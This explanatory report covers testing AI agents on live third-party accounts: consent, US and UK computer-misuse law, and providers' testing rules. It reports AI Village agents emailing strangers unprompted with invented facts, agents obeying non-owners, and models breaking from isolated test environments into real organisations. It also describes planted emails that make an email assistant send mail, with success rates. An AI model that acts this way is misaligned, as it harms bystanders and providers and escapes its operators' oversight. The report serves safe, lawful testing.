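# Testing AI agents on live third-party accounts: permission, provider protections and safe limits

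## What does it mean to test an AI agent on someone else's service?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a programming interface, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". Most agents work in a loop. A language model reads an instruction and picks a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks again until the job is finished or something stops it. An agent with access to a mailbox carries out the request "clear up my inbox" through a series of searches, replies, labels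 and deletions.

People want agents to do many jobs on services run by other companies, such as email, calendars, shops and booking sites. Developers of these agents will eventually want to test them on those services. The company that runs the service, called the provider, often had no part in building the agent and has not agreed to the test.

### How an agent acts through an account

With a password session, the agent logs in as a person would. The service gives the browser a small file called a session cookie, and treats every request that carries it as coming from the account holder, the person or organisation to whom the provider issued the account. The agent can then do almost anything the account holder could do by clicking. The agents in AI Village, a public experiment, use an ordinary browser in this way. The programmer Willison (2025) went through their logs in *How Rob Pike got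 spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* and found that they spent a lot of time working out which Gmail button to press.

An access token usually gives narrower access than a password. The account holder signs in on the provider's own page, sees which permissions an outside application is requesting, and agrees. The provider then issues the application a token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions, which the account holder can cancel later without changing the password. OAuth is the common standard for this. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes a typical case: a user of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, approves the connection on Google's OAuth screen, and Claude can then reach whatever that user can reach in Gmail. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists the available tools, including ones for searching, sending, replying, forwarding, creating filters and marking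 messages as spam. According to *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Drive* (Gangwar, 2026), Claude gained the ability to send mail in August 2026; before that, it could summarise mail but not answer it.

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service's API (application programming interface), the part of the service meant for software. The provider typically issues the key to an account or a project, and any program that has the key can use it, including an AI agent.

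These routes differ in how much the agent can do and how easily somebody can cut it off, but in all of them the provider's service carries out the action. An email assistant's software decides to send a message, but the provider's servers accept it, count it against the account's limits, keep a copy and deliver it. A test message goes through the same steps as any other. So testing an agent on any live account, meaning an account on a provider's production service where actions have real effects, also means acting on the provider's service.

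Careful design can reduce those effects without removing them. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. Its software blocked only the final request in each task, the one that would have placed the order or filed the application. No site received a false order, but the sites still had to handle the page loads, searches, logins and form-filling that came before that request. Many failed runs were retry loops, some against the sites' anti-bot walls, and the longest failed run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 354 tool calls.

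### The five parties

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received an email thanking him for his life's work. An AI Village agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written and sent it, and Pike was furious. Sage, the non-profit behind the experiment, had given its agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness" and a Google Workspace account each. This small case includes every party that a test of this kind can involve.

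| Party | In the Pike case | What it controls | What it can consent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester: runs the test and answers for what the agent does in it | Sage | The task, the agent's tools, when to stop | Risks to its own systems, money and reputation |
| Account holder | Sage | The login, the tokens, the contents of the account | Use of its own account and data |
| Provider | Google | The servers, the limits, the locks and bans | Load on its servers and tests of its defences |
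| Bystander: anyone else whom the test affects | Rob Pike | Almost nothing before the message arrives | Contact with himself, and with nobody else |
| Developer of the agent or its model | Anthropic | The model's training and the terms for using it | Use of its model in the test |

None of these consents covers the next row. An account holder can let an agent read and send mail, but she cannot consent for the company whose servers send it or the people who receive it. Melcher, Culp and Harned, lawyers who advise companies that build agents, warn in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that some platforms may contest an agent's right of access even when its user has authorised it. Authorisation here means permission for a given action from the party entitled to give it. How the law treats it is a long, separate question. The technical side is also unsettled, and Booth and colleagues have asked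 the public how systems should handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone.

The account holder is also not always the person who uses the account. In a company, it is usually the employer. For example, Anthropic lets the owners of business plans allow Claude to search and summarise email but not send it, and individual users cannot override the setting. A tester who has an employee's permission may therefore still lack the employer's permission.

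Bystanders have the weakest position, since they usually learn of the test from its effects. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Schneier (2026) printed an unsolicited email that claimed to be from an autonomous Claude instance with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Somebody had set that agent running, and Schneier had no say in it. The AI Village agents had also been writing to strangers well before Christmas. Over two weeks, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, they attempted to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, most of which contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails reached nobody, but a mail service still has to accept and process a message to a non-existent address before it can return it.

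The developer's role in the table is easy to overlook when the tester is a different organisation. Willison saw people online blaming Anthropic for the email to Pike, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. A developer can train a model to behave better and forbid certain uses of it, but it cannot give a tester permission to do anything on Google's services.

### Three places to run the same test

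The simplest arrangement is to test the agent on the tester's own server. The tester builds or borrows a replica (a copy or imitation of a service, with no real users) and runs the agent in it. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes REAL-bench as a self-contained set of replicas of popular sites, including Gmail. No outside mail provider is involved and no stranger receives anything. The model's developer may still be involved, because the model often runs on the developer's machines and under its terms. Outsiders are protected only if the server is really closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that its models had broken into three real organisations from test environments that were supposed to have no internet access.

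Testers who use their own accounts at an outside provider don't need separate permission from an account holder. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an agent on a rented server and connected it to their own test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, plus a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The data at risk was theirs, but the providers were still involved, and a test like this can also affect bystanders as soon as the agent writes to someone outside it. AI Village also used its own accounts, but that did little for Pike because he was outside the test. Closing the accounts might not have confined the agents either. As Willison points out, they had unrestricted use of a computer and could have signed up for webmail elsewhere, so Sage had to rely at least partly on instructions not to send unsolicited mail.

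Testing an agent in another person's account at an outside provider involves the tester, the account holder, the provider and the people whose messages are in the account. A customer who connects her mailbox to an assistant has agreed to let it work for her, but she may not have agreed to be the subject of an experiment, so the tester has to ask. Her mailbox also holds messages from people who never dealt with the tester. If the test goes wrong, the provider may lock her out, while the tester's own mail is unaffected.

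### Why testers want live accounts

Given all this, the obvious advice is to stay on one's own server. Testers have decent reasons for not wanting to.

Imitations of a live service leave things out. *WebForge* (2026) lists pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays among the distractions that cleaner test sites omit, and an AI agent in its site-building software adds them back automatically. These distractions are easy to imitate, but behaviour behind the login is harder. *WebHarbor* (2026) notes that a replica can look right and still have the wrong logic for accounts, bookings or payments. For email, Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulated test can record that an agent tried to send something unsafe, yet miss details such as the account's contacts, attachments and authorisation, and whether the message was delivered.

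The scores differ as well. The best of the eight models in *ClawBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Both had scored far higher on established benchmarks, several of which run on closed copies. These models date from early 2026, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how agents perform now. The gap is also hard to interpret, because *ClawBench* has harder tasks than many older benchmarks, with more forms to fill in, and the sites blocked some of the agents outright. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) makes a more general point that failures on live sites reflect a mix of the agent's limits and the site's restrictions.

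Live testing is therefore more realistic but in some ways a worse experiment, because pages change between runs and bot detection interferes. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that it is hard to check automatically whether the agent succeeded when the site keeps changing. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) concludes that controlled and live evaluations complement each other and that neither can replace the other. That seems right, so a tester can have a good reason to want a live account, but they should be able to say what they would learn from it that a controlled test couldn't show.

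Provider protections are the measures a provider uses against overload and misuse. They include rate limits, which cap how many requests or actions a service accepts in a given time, and abuse detection, the automated or human review that looks for signs of fraud, spam or attack and acts on them. They also include challenges, locks and bans. An outside tester who builds a replica of the service can only guess how these protections will respond.

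### The email assistant

Suppose a firm has built an email assistant. Customers connect their mailboxes at an outside mail provider, and the assistant reads, sorts and answers their mail. The firm rents the language model from a developer. It wants to let the assistant send messages without asking each time, but first it wants to know whether a planted message could make the assistant send bulk mail.

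A planted message is an email from an outsider who hopes the assistant will treat its text as an instruction. Researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. The customer asks for something harmless, such as a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant fetches the new messages, including the planted one, and adds their text to the model's input along with the customer's request. If the model treats the planted text as part of that request, it starts calling the send tool. Everything up to this point happens in software that the firm controls or rents. The provider then receives the outgoing messages and either delivers or stops them.

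The worry is reasonable. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is a dataset of attempts to make an email assistant obey a received message over its user. In *LivePI*, planted emails achieved the attacker's goal in 1 of 50 cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 10 of 50 with GPT-5.3-Codex, with three other models in between. The goals were things like forwarding a summary of the inbox to an outsider, and none involved bulk mail, so the figures show that planted emails sometimes work but don't answer the firm's question. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of agents with live tools, records agents that obeyed people who did not own them and agents that used up resources unchecked, which are roughly the two failures that bulk mail would combine.

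A human approval step would catch much of this if the person reads what they approve. By default, Anthropic's connector asks for approval before sending each email. In its Auto mode, the assistant can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic says the check can miss things. The firm wants to offer something like Auto mode, so it cannot assume that a person will review each email before it is sent.

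The result the firm is looking for is itself the harm. A live test does almost no harm if the assistant ignores the planted message, but if the assistant obeys, a real account sends bulk mail through a real provider. The firm can reduce the harm by opening its own account, so that no customer is at risk, and by addressing every message to mailboxes it also owns, so that no stranger receives anything. A sudden burst of near-identical messages still passes through the provider's servers, though, and the provider has no particular reason to think it isn't spam.

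So the firm has to establish both whether it may act in this account and whether it may trigger the provider's defences, because permission for one does not imply permission for the other.

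## Whose permission does the law require?

The main US statute on unauthorized computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. Anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information that way commits a federal crime. The Act covers practically every computer on the internet. A company can also sue under it if the access cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

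The Act does not define "authorization" or specify who can give it. The email assistant has the customer's permission, but nobody has asked the mail provider. Courts have had to decide whether the customer's permission is enough, and their first cases involved much simpler software.

### Three cases before AI agents

Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. In December 2008, it offered its members a chance to win $100 for bringing in friends, and when a member clicked to agree, Power used her Facebook account to send invitations. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

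In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Facebook on the hacking claim. The judges accepted that Power could at first have reasonably taken its members' consent for permission, but not after it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. They compared the case to a bank throwing out a man who arrives with a shotgun, even though a friend has lent him the key to a safe deposit box there. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Day, summarizes the holding as a rule that a platform can revoke a third party's access even where users willingly shared their passwords.

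The court also said that breaking a site's terms of use is not enough by itself for liability. Facebook reached the $5,000 by counting the hours its staff spent investigating Power and responding to it. A provider investigating a strange burst of activity from a test could reach that sum quickly.

The facts of *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) are closer to testing. A group of academics planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminate. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers sued to establish that the government could not prosecute them for providing it. Judge John Bates, in the federal trial court in Washington, held that breaking a public website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, and he dismissed the case because the researchers' plan therefore didn't expose them to prosecution under the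 Act. His reasoning helps anyone who opens a test account under an invented name, although it doesn't bind other courts.

A year later, the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as certain files or databases, and not by obtaining permitted information for a bad purpose. The Court described this as a question of whether the gates are up or down. It also described "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one, which became very important five years later.

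The Court left open whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or whether a contract term could also count. Lower courts have mostly been reluctant to treat breaches of terms of service as crimes, but this is only a trend, and a tester can't be sure that a court will follow it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeal to apply the CFAA to an AI agent concerned shopping with Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the browser fetches the page from Amazon's servers and displays it. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating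 the page. The Assistant then carries out those instructions in the user's browser. On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the two companies mainly disagreed about disclosure. Perplexity had chosen not to send a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent. Amazon tried technical blocks, sent a cease-and-desist letter, and sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

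On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She considered the question close but found that Amazon would probably win, because the Assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. This is roughly the rule from *Power Ventures*. The order covered the protected areas of the store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026) and required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it could take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

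On 4 August, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. They focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers and spent little time on whether Amazon had given permission. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which covers people and companies. The judges held that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so the word does not cover it. Perplexity is a company, but its servers had not communicated with Amazon's, so it had not entered Amazon's system in the *Van Buren* sense. The judges drew on a brief from the digital rights group EFF and its allies for this technical point. They also rejected the idea that Perplexity had used the Assistant to get in, because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to gaining entry. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

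The panel said *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter because most of that opinion concerned authorisation, not access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* also notes a difference in design, which is that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

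The judges kept their ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided what "access" means in these two statutes, for this product and on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which covers civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

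There are reasonable objections to the ruling's conclusion that the Assistant's acts belong wholly to the user. The Assistant could not have found its way around Amazon without Perplexity's instructions, which the UK law firm Bristows, in *Agentic AI*, finds hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Amazon made a similar argument in its petition for a rehearing, which MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) dates to 18 August. A user might say only "order paper towels", Amazon argued, and Perplexity's system would then pick Amazon, present the stored login and click through the secured pages. The user in this example never chose to visit Amazon. This is probably Amazon's best argument, and it will get stronger as people give agents vaguer instructions.

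On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon returned to the trial court with an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now says that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges understood, the August ruling loses much of its factual basis.

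At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). A judge at this stage generally takes the allegations as true, so Amazon still has to prove them.

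### What follows for a tester

None of these cases was about testing an agent, so what follows is inference. The August decision helped a developer because somebody else was using its tool, but a tester is using the agent herself. She sets the task, starts the agent and decides when to stop it, so on the court's reasoning she is the user and the one accessing the site. A developer's staff are in the same position when they try out their own agent on a live site. The decision therefore offers very little protection to the person running an agent, though people have read it as a victory for AI agents. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users, and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them.

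The tester's authorisation depends on whose account she uses and whether the provider has objected. If she opened the account herself and the provider has not objected, she probably does not violate the CFAA, even if the terms forbid automation. If she works in a customer's account, she has the customer's consent, as Power had its members' consent, but that may authorise her only until the provider objects.

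Objections can be easy to miss. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit noted that bypassing an IP block would not by itself create liability, because the person blocked may not realise the block is meant for them. Amazon's recent messages are much clearer. When it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, users saw a pop-up saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. In an automated test, only the agent might see that pop-up. A court could still decide that the tester had received the notice, since she chose to leave the agent unwatched. She should make sure that any such message stops the run and reaches a person.

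Where the agent runs also matters. Cooley warns that an AI company might count as accessing a site if it exercises greater control over its agent, or if its servers contact the site's servers directly. Many test agents work this way, including the one that Zhao and colleagues ran on a rented server. The email assistant does too, because the firm's servers use the customer's token to call the mail provider's API. The firm therefore cannot use Perplexity's main defence, whether it is running a test or serving customers. But the provider issued that token through its own consent screen, so it has agreed to some access by the firm. Whether that agreement covers a test depends on the provider's rules for developers and researchers.

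Another part of the CFAA is more relevant to the bulk-mail test. It makes it a crime to send something to a computer and intentionally cause damage without authorisation, and "damage" includes making a system less available. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court considered a case against a union that had flooded a homebuilder with phone calls and emails. The court rejected the access claim, since anyone may call or email a company, but let the damage claim go ahead. A few hundred test messages would hardly slow a large mail provider, and the firm doesn't intend them to. But a test meant to find how much mail the service can handle before it fails would be dangerous legally as well as technically. Permission to log in would be no defence, because nobody would have given permission for the damage.

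### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline CFAA charges against good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. The policy does not protect someone who looks for flaws to extort the computer's owner.

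Under the same policy, prosecutors should not bring charges merely because somebody broke the terms of a website open to the public. One of the Department's examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, as the *Sandvig* researchers had wanted to do. But the policy also follows *Power Ventures*, and treats authorisation as ended once someone receives a clear written cease-and-desist notice.

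Agent tests do not fit these conditions neatly. In the email example, the flaw is in the firm's assistant, but the computer that the firm accesses belongs to the mail provider. The firm could say that its findings protect people who use email, and a prosecutor might well agree. It would have more trouble meeting the condition about avoiding harm if it were testing whether the assistant would send real bulk mail. Many agent tests are also unrelated to security. A developer who wants to know whether an agent can book the right flight is doing ordinary product testing, which the research part of the policy does not cover.

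Even a tester who meets every condition has no immunity. The policy is the Department's instruction to its own lawyers, and the Department can change it. It gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. Most importantly, it doesn't affect private lawsuits, such as Amazon's against Perplexity. Only the provider can promise that it won't sue, and some providers do so in a safe harbour.

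### The United Kingdom

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove any financial loss or that the person obtained anything.

The Act is more explicit than the CFAA about whose permission counts. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from anyone who is. This test still leaves some doubt about mailboxes, because a customer's right to decide who reads her messages hardly entitles her to let someone strain the provider's servers.

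Perplexity's argument would probably be harder to make under this wording, because the offence also covers someone who intends to *enable* access. A developer could therefore be liable even if a court held that the user, not the developer, gained access. A better argument would be that the user's consent made the access authorised, or that the developer honestly believed it did. This too is inference, and Bristows' comments concern only the US ruling.

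Section 3 of the Act covers unauthorised acts committed with intent to impair a computer, or with recklessness about impairing it. The maximum sentence is ten years. *DPP v Lennon* (2006), decided under an earlier version of the section, is close to the bulk-mail test. A teenager who had lost his job used a program to send his former employer around five million emails. His defence was that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court agreed that it generally does, but not to email sent to disrupt its system. The judges considered how the company would have responded if he had asked first. It would have seen no need for him to ask before sending one email about his dismissal, but would have answered differently about five million. A tester can ask herself how a provider would respond to a request to run her test.

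The UK Act has no specific defence for security research. CyberUp, a cyber security industry campaign, has argued for one for years. The government began reviewing the Act in 2021 and consulted on changes in 2023, but left the question of a defence for further work. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. This was an intention, not a bill, so UK testers should check what has happened since. Unlike the US policy, a statutory defence could be relied on in court. It might have the same problem with agent tests, though, if it covered only people looking for vulnerabilities in the provider's system.

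### Crime, breach and wrong

Much of the confusion about permission comes from failing to distinguish between committing a crime, breaking a contract, and wronging somebody in some other way.

The case of hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, shows that the first two can lead to different results. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping public data was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. Later that year, according to Ropes & Gray, a trial court found that hiQ had still broken LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A fake test profile can therefore be legal under criminal law and still lead to an expensive breach of contract claim.

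A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to its users, including those who "allow" or "enable" an agent, not to third parties like Perplexity. A tester with her own Amazon account has accepted those conditions. If she borrows a customer's account, the customer may be the one in breach, and any account Amazon closed would be the customer's. This is the easiest of the three problems to solve in advance because the provider can waive a breach of its own terms.

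Tort law covers only some of the remaining cases. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff on six occasions. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property such as computers. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor slowed them down. The time staff lost reading and discussing the messages did not count as harm to the machines.

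The AI Village email to Rob Pike caused even less disruption to computer systems. Pike had no contract with Sage, and prosecution over one polite thank-you note seems very unlikely. He still had a fair complaint, because Sage had used him in an experiment without asking. His complaint would have been just as fair even if Google had approved the whole experiment in writing.

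## What testing do providers themselves allow?

A provider's approval removes most of the legal doubt about running a test on its service, though Google's approval would not have answered Rob Pike's complaint. Many technology companies approve certain kinds of test in advance through published rules. They wrote these rules mainly for security researchers and for customers checking their own defences, so someone testing an AI agent has to work out how the rules apply to her.

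### What customers may test

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software, which customers use to build their own services. Customers often want to run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Amazon Web Services (AWS) doesn't require approval for penetration tests on resources in the customer's own account. Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for Azure, its cloud platform, in June 2017. According to Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, Google Cloud customers don't have to notify Google as long as their tests affect only their own projects.

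This freedom covers only what the customer runs on the service, not the service itself. AWS lets customers attack software they installed on a rented server, but does not let them test the AWS systems that run the server. Google forbids customers from testing its services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities, or to evade filtering capabilities" unless their contract expressly permits it.

Microsoft also publishes a longer set of rules for all its online services. Microsoft encourages researchers to create test accounts or trial tenants (each customer's separate part of a shared service) and check whether one can access another. Researchers may also try to make Microsoft's AI systems break the restrictions in their system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model. They may not access other customers' data, use Microsoft's services for phishing, or run automated tests that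 generate excessive traffic. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any test, even a valid one.

Identity providers, which handle logins for other companies' apps, tend to be stricter, probably because an outage at one of them can lock people out of many apps at once. Auth0's *Penetration Testing Policy* allows only paying customers to test anything that involves Auth0's infrastructure, and they need approval at least seven days ahead. The request must state the times, the purpose, the tools, the addresses the traffic will come from and the number of requests per second, which must stay within Auth0's normal rate limits. The customer also names two people Auth0 can reach throughout the test, and Auth0 may block the customer's tenant if it can't reach them. Before the test starts, Auth0 moves the tenant out of its production environment. Ory, another identity provider, requires ten business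 days' notice and limits login tests to identities that the customer owns or controls.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, pays outsiders to find security flaws and publishes rules for their testing. Under its *Rules of Engagement*, researchers may not affect other users, and must use their own accounts when they look for ways around access controls. GitHub allows automated tools within reason. One scan of one machine is fine, but 65,000 requests in two minutes is excessive. GitHub may suspend the account and ban the IP address that sends excessive traffic.

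The rules vary even within one company. Azure China, for example, still requires an approval form and seven days' notice. A tester therefore has to find the rules for the exact service and region she plans to use.

### Heavy traffic

Most of these companies have separate rules for high-traffic tests. A load test measures how well a system handles many requests, while a denial-of-service attack sends so many that the system stops working for other people. The two can look alike from outside. AWS distinguishes them by whether the target is expected to handle the traffic or the tester is deliberately trying to overwhelm it.

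AWS used to require customers to announce security tests in advance. It explained in an early post on its News Blog that tests were often indistinguishable from real attacks, and that advance notice would keep it from responding as if the customer's servers were under attack. AWS has since dropped the requirement for ordinary penetration tests, but it and other providers still want notice of heavy traffic.

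Of these rules, AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* are probably the closest to the bulk-mail test. They cover a service for running contact centres, which AWS bars customers from penetration testing. Before approving a load test, AWS staff consider whether it could affect outsiders and whether somebody might detect or report it as abuse. Even with written approval, the customer remains responsible for any damage to AWS, other customers or outsiders.

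| Service | Rule for heavy traffic |
|---|---|
| AWS, general | Request at least 14 business days ahead for network stress tests above the published limits |
| AWS, Connect Customer | Written approval two weeks ahead; tests only between 6pm and 6am; an emergency contact on call |
| Microsoft Azure | No denial-of-service tests, except simulations through approved partners |
| Auth0 | Enterprise customers only; written approval and 14 days' notice; one load test a year, with up to two repeats |
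| GitHub | Denial-of-service research only in the researcher's own repositories, or on a copy of GitHub's software that she runs herself; stop at the first sign of an effect on the live service |

Some companies ban high-volume tests. An older version of Oracle's cloud rules bans load tests even on the customer's own resources. Supabase, which hosts databases and logins for app developers, lets customers test their own projects but bans request flooding.

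### What this leaves for a mailbox

These rules give customers broad permission to test whatever they run. Customers run a lot of software on a rented server but hardly anything in a mailbox, where they control some messages and settings and the provider runs the rest. The firm with the email assistant therefore gains much less from these rules than a company testing its own website on the same provider's cloud.

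Suppose the firm's test mailboxes are on Google Workspace, Google's package of email and office software for organisations. Google applies its acceptable use policy to Workspace and to customers' use of its AI agent services, and the policy bans unsolicited mass email. The firm could argue that mail between its own mailboxes is not unsolicited, and that it is testing its assistant, not Gmail. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the second no longer holds if the firm also records how many messages Google accepts before blocking the account, because it would then be testing the service to find its limitations.

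Microsoft's 2017 change applies only to Azure, but its broader testing rules cover its office software. Those rules limit tests to the tester's own tenant, and a large enough burst of email could count as excessive traffic.

AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lists pursuing flaws that send unsolicited bulk messages as out of scope, which is very close to the firm's question. AWS permanently disqualifies anyone who does this from its disclosure programme. Under AWS's rules, a customer's permission for a test can cover only that customer's own accounts and resources, and it does not authorise abusive activity through any AWS service.

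The firm's best option is to describe the test to the provider and ask whether it is allowed. AWS strongly encourages researchers to let it review their methods before they start testing.

### How a bug bounty grants permission

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. The company lists the sites and products researchers may test and sets rules for testing them. GitHub treats research that follows its rules as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and promises not to sue over accidental or good-faith violations. It also waives any site policies that conflict with the permitted research. GitHub can permit testing on its own computers and does so in advance, so the bounty addresses both criminal liability and breach of contract.

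GitHub cannot authorize testing on anyone else's computers. Other companies run some of the sites on GitHub's subdomains, and GitHub tells researchers not to test those. It also warns them that it cannot stop a third party from suing. A parent company's permission doesn't necessarily cover its subsidiaries. Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn, but its rules exclude both. An agent that starts on a permitted site can leave the bounty's scope by following one link.

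A bounty programme may also ban automated tools, which is a problem for anyone testing an agent. HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, treats these bans as binding, according to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). Running a scanner where a ban applies counts as misconduct, even if it finds a real flaw. HackerOne's code of conduct also lists excessive traffic and out-of-scope reports as misuse, and a third offence brings a permanent ban.

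Some companies ask researchers to label their accounts. GitHub recommends adding a HackerOne email address, and Microsoft asks Azure researchers to put "MSOBB" in the account or tenant name where possible. A label helps staff tell a researcher from an attacker, but GitHub says researchers who use one must still follow the rules.

### Safe harbours for AI research

Bug bounties developed around security flaws, but much AI research studies other problems. A researcher who persuades a chatbot to give dangerous advice may violate the developer's usage policy without breaking into a computer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that this discourages useful work. They asked AI developers for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules. They also asked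 for a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

The technical promise matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also say that fear of suspension pushed researchers towards less sensitive topics. Their evidence for this is informal discussion among themselves and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

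Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of the seven major developers in the group's review offered comprehensive protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a later paper from the group, covers how outsiders should report flaws. HackerOne lists it among the recommendations behind its safe harbour for AI research.

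HackerOne (2026) launched its safe harbour for AI research in January. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms, and support researchers if third parties pursue them. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, so it offers less than Longpre and colleagues wanted.

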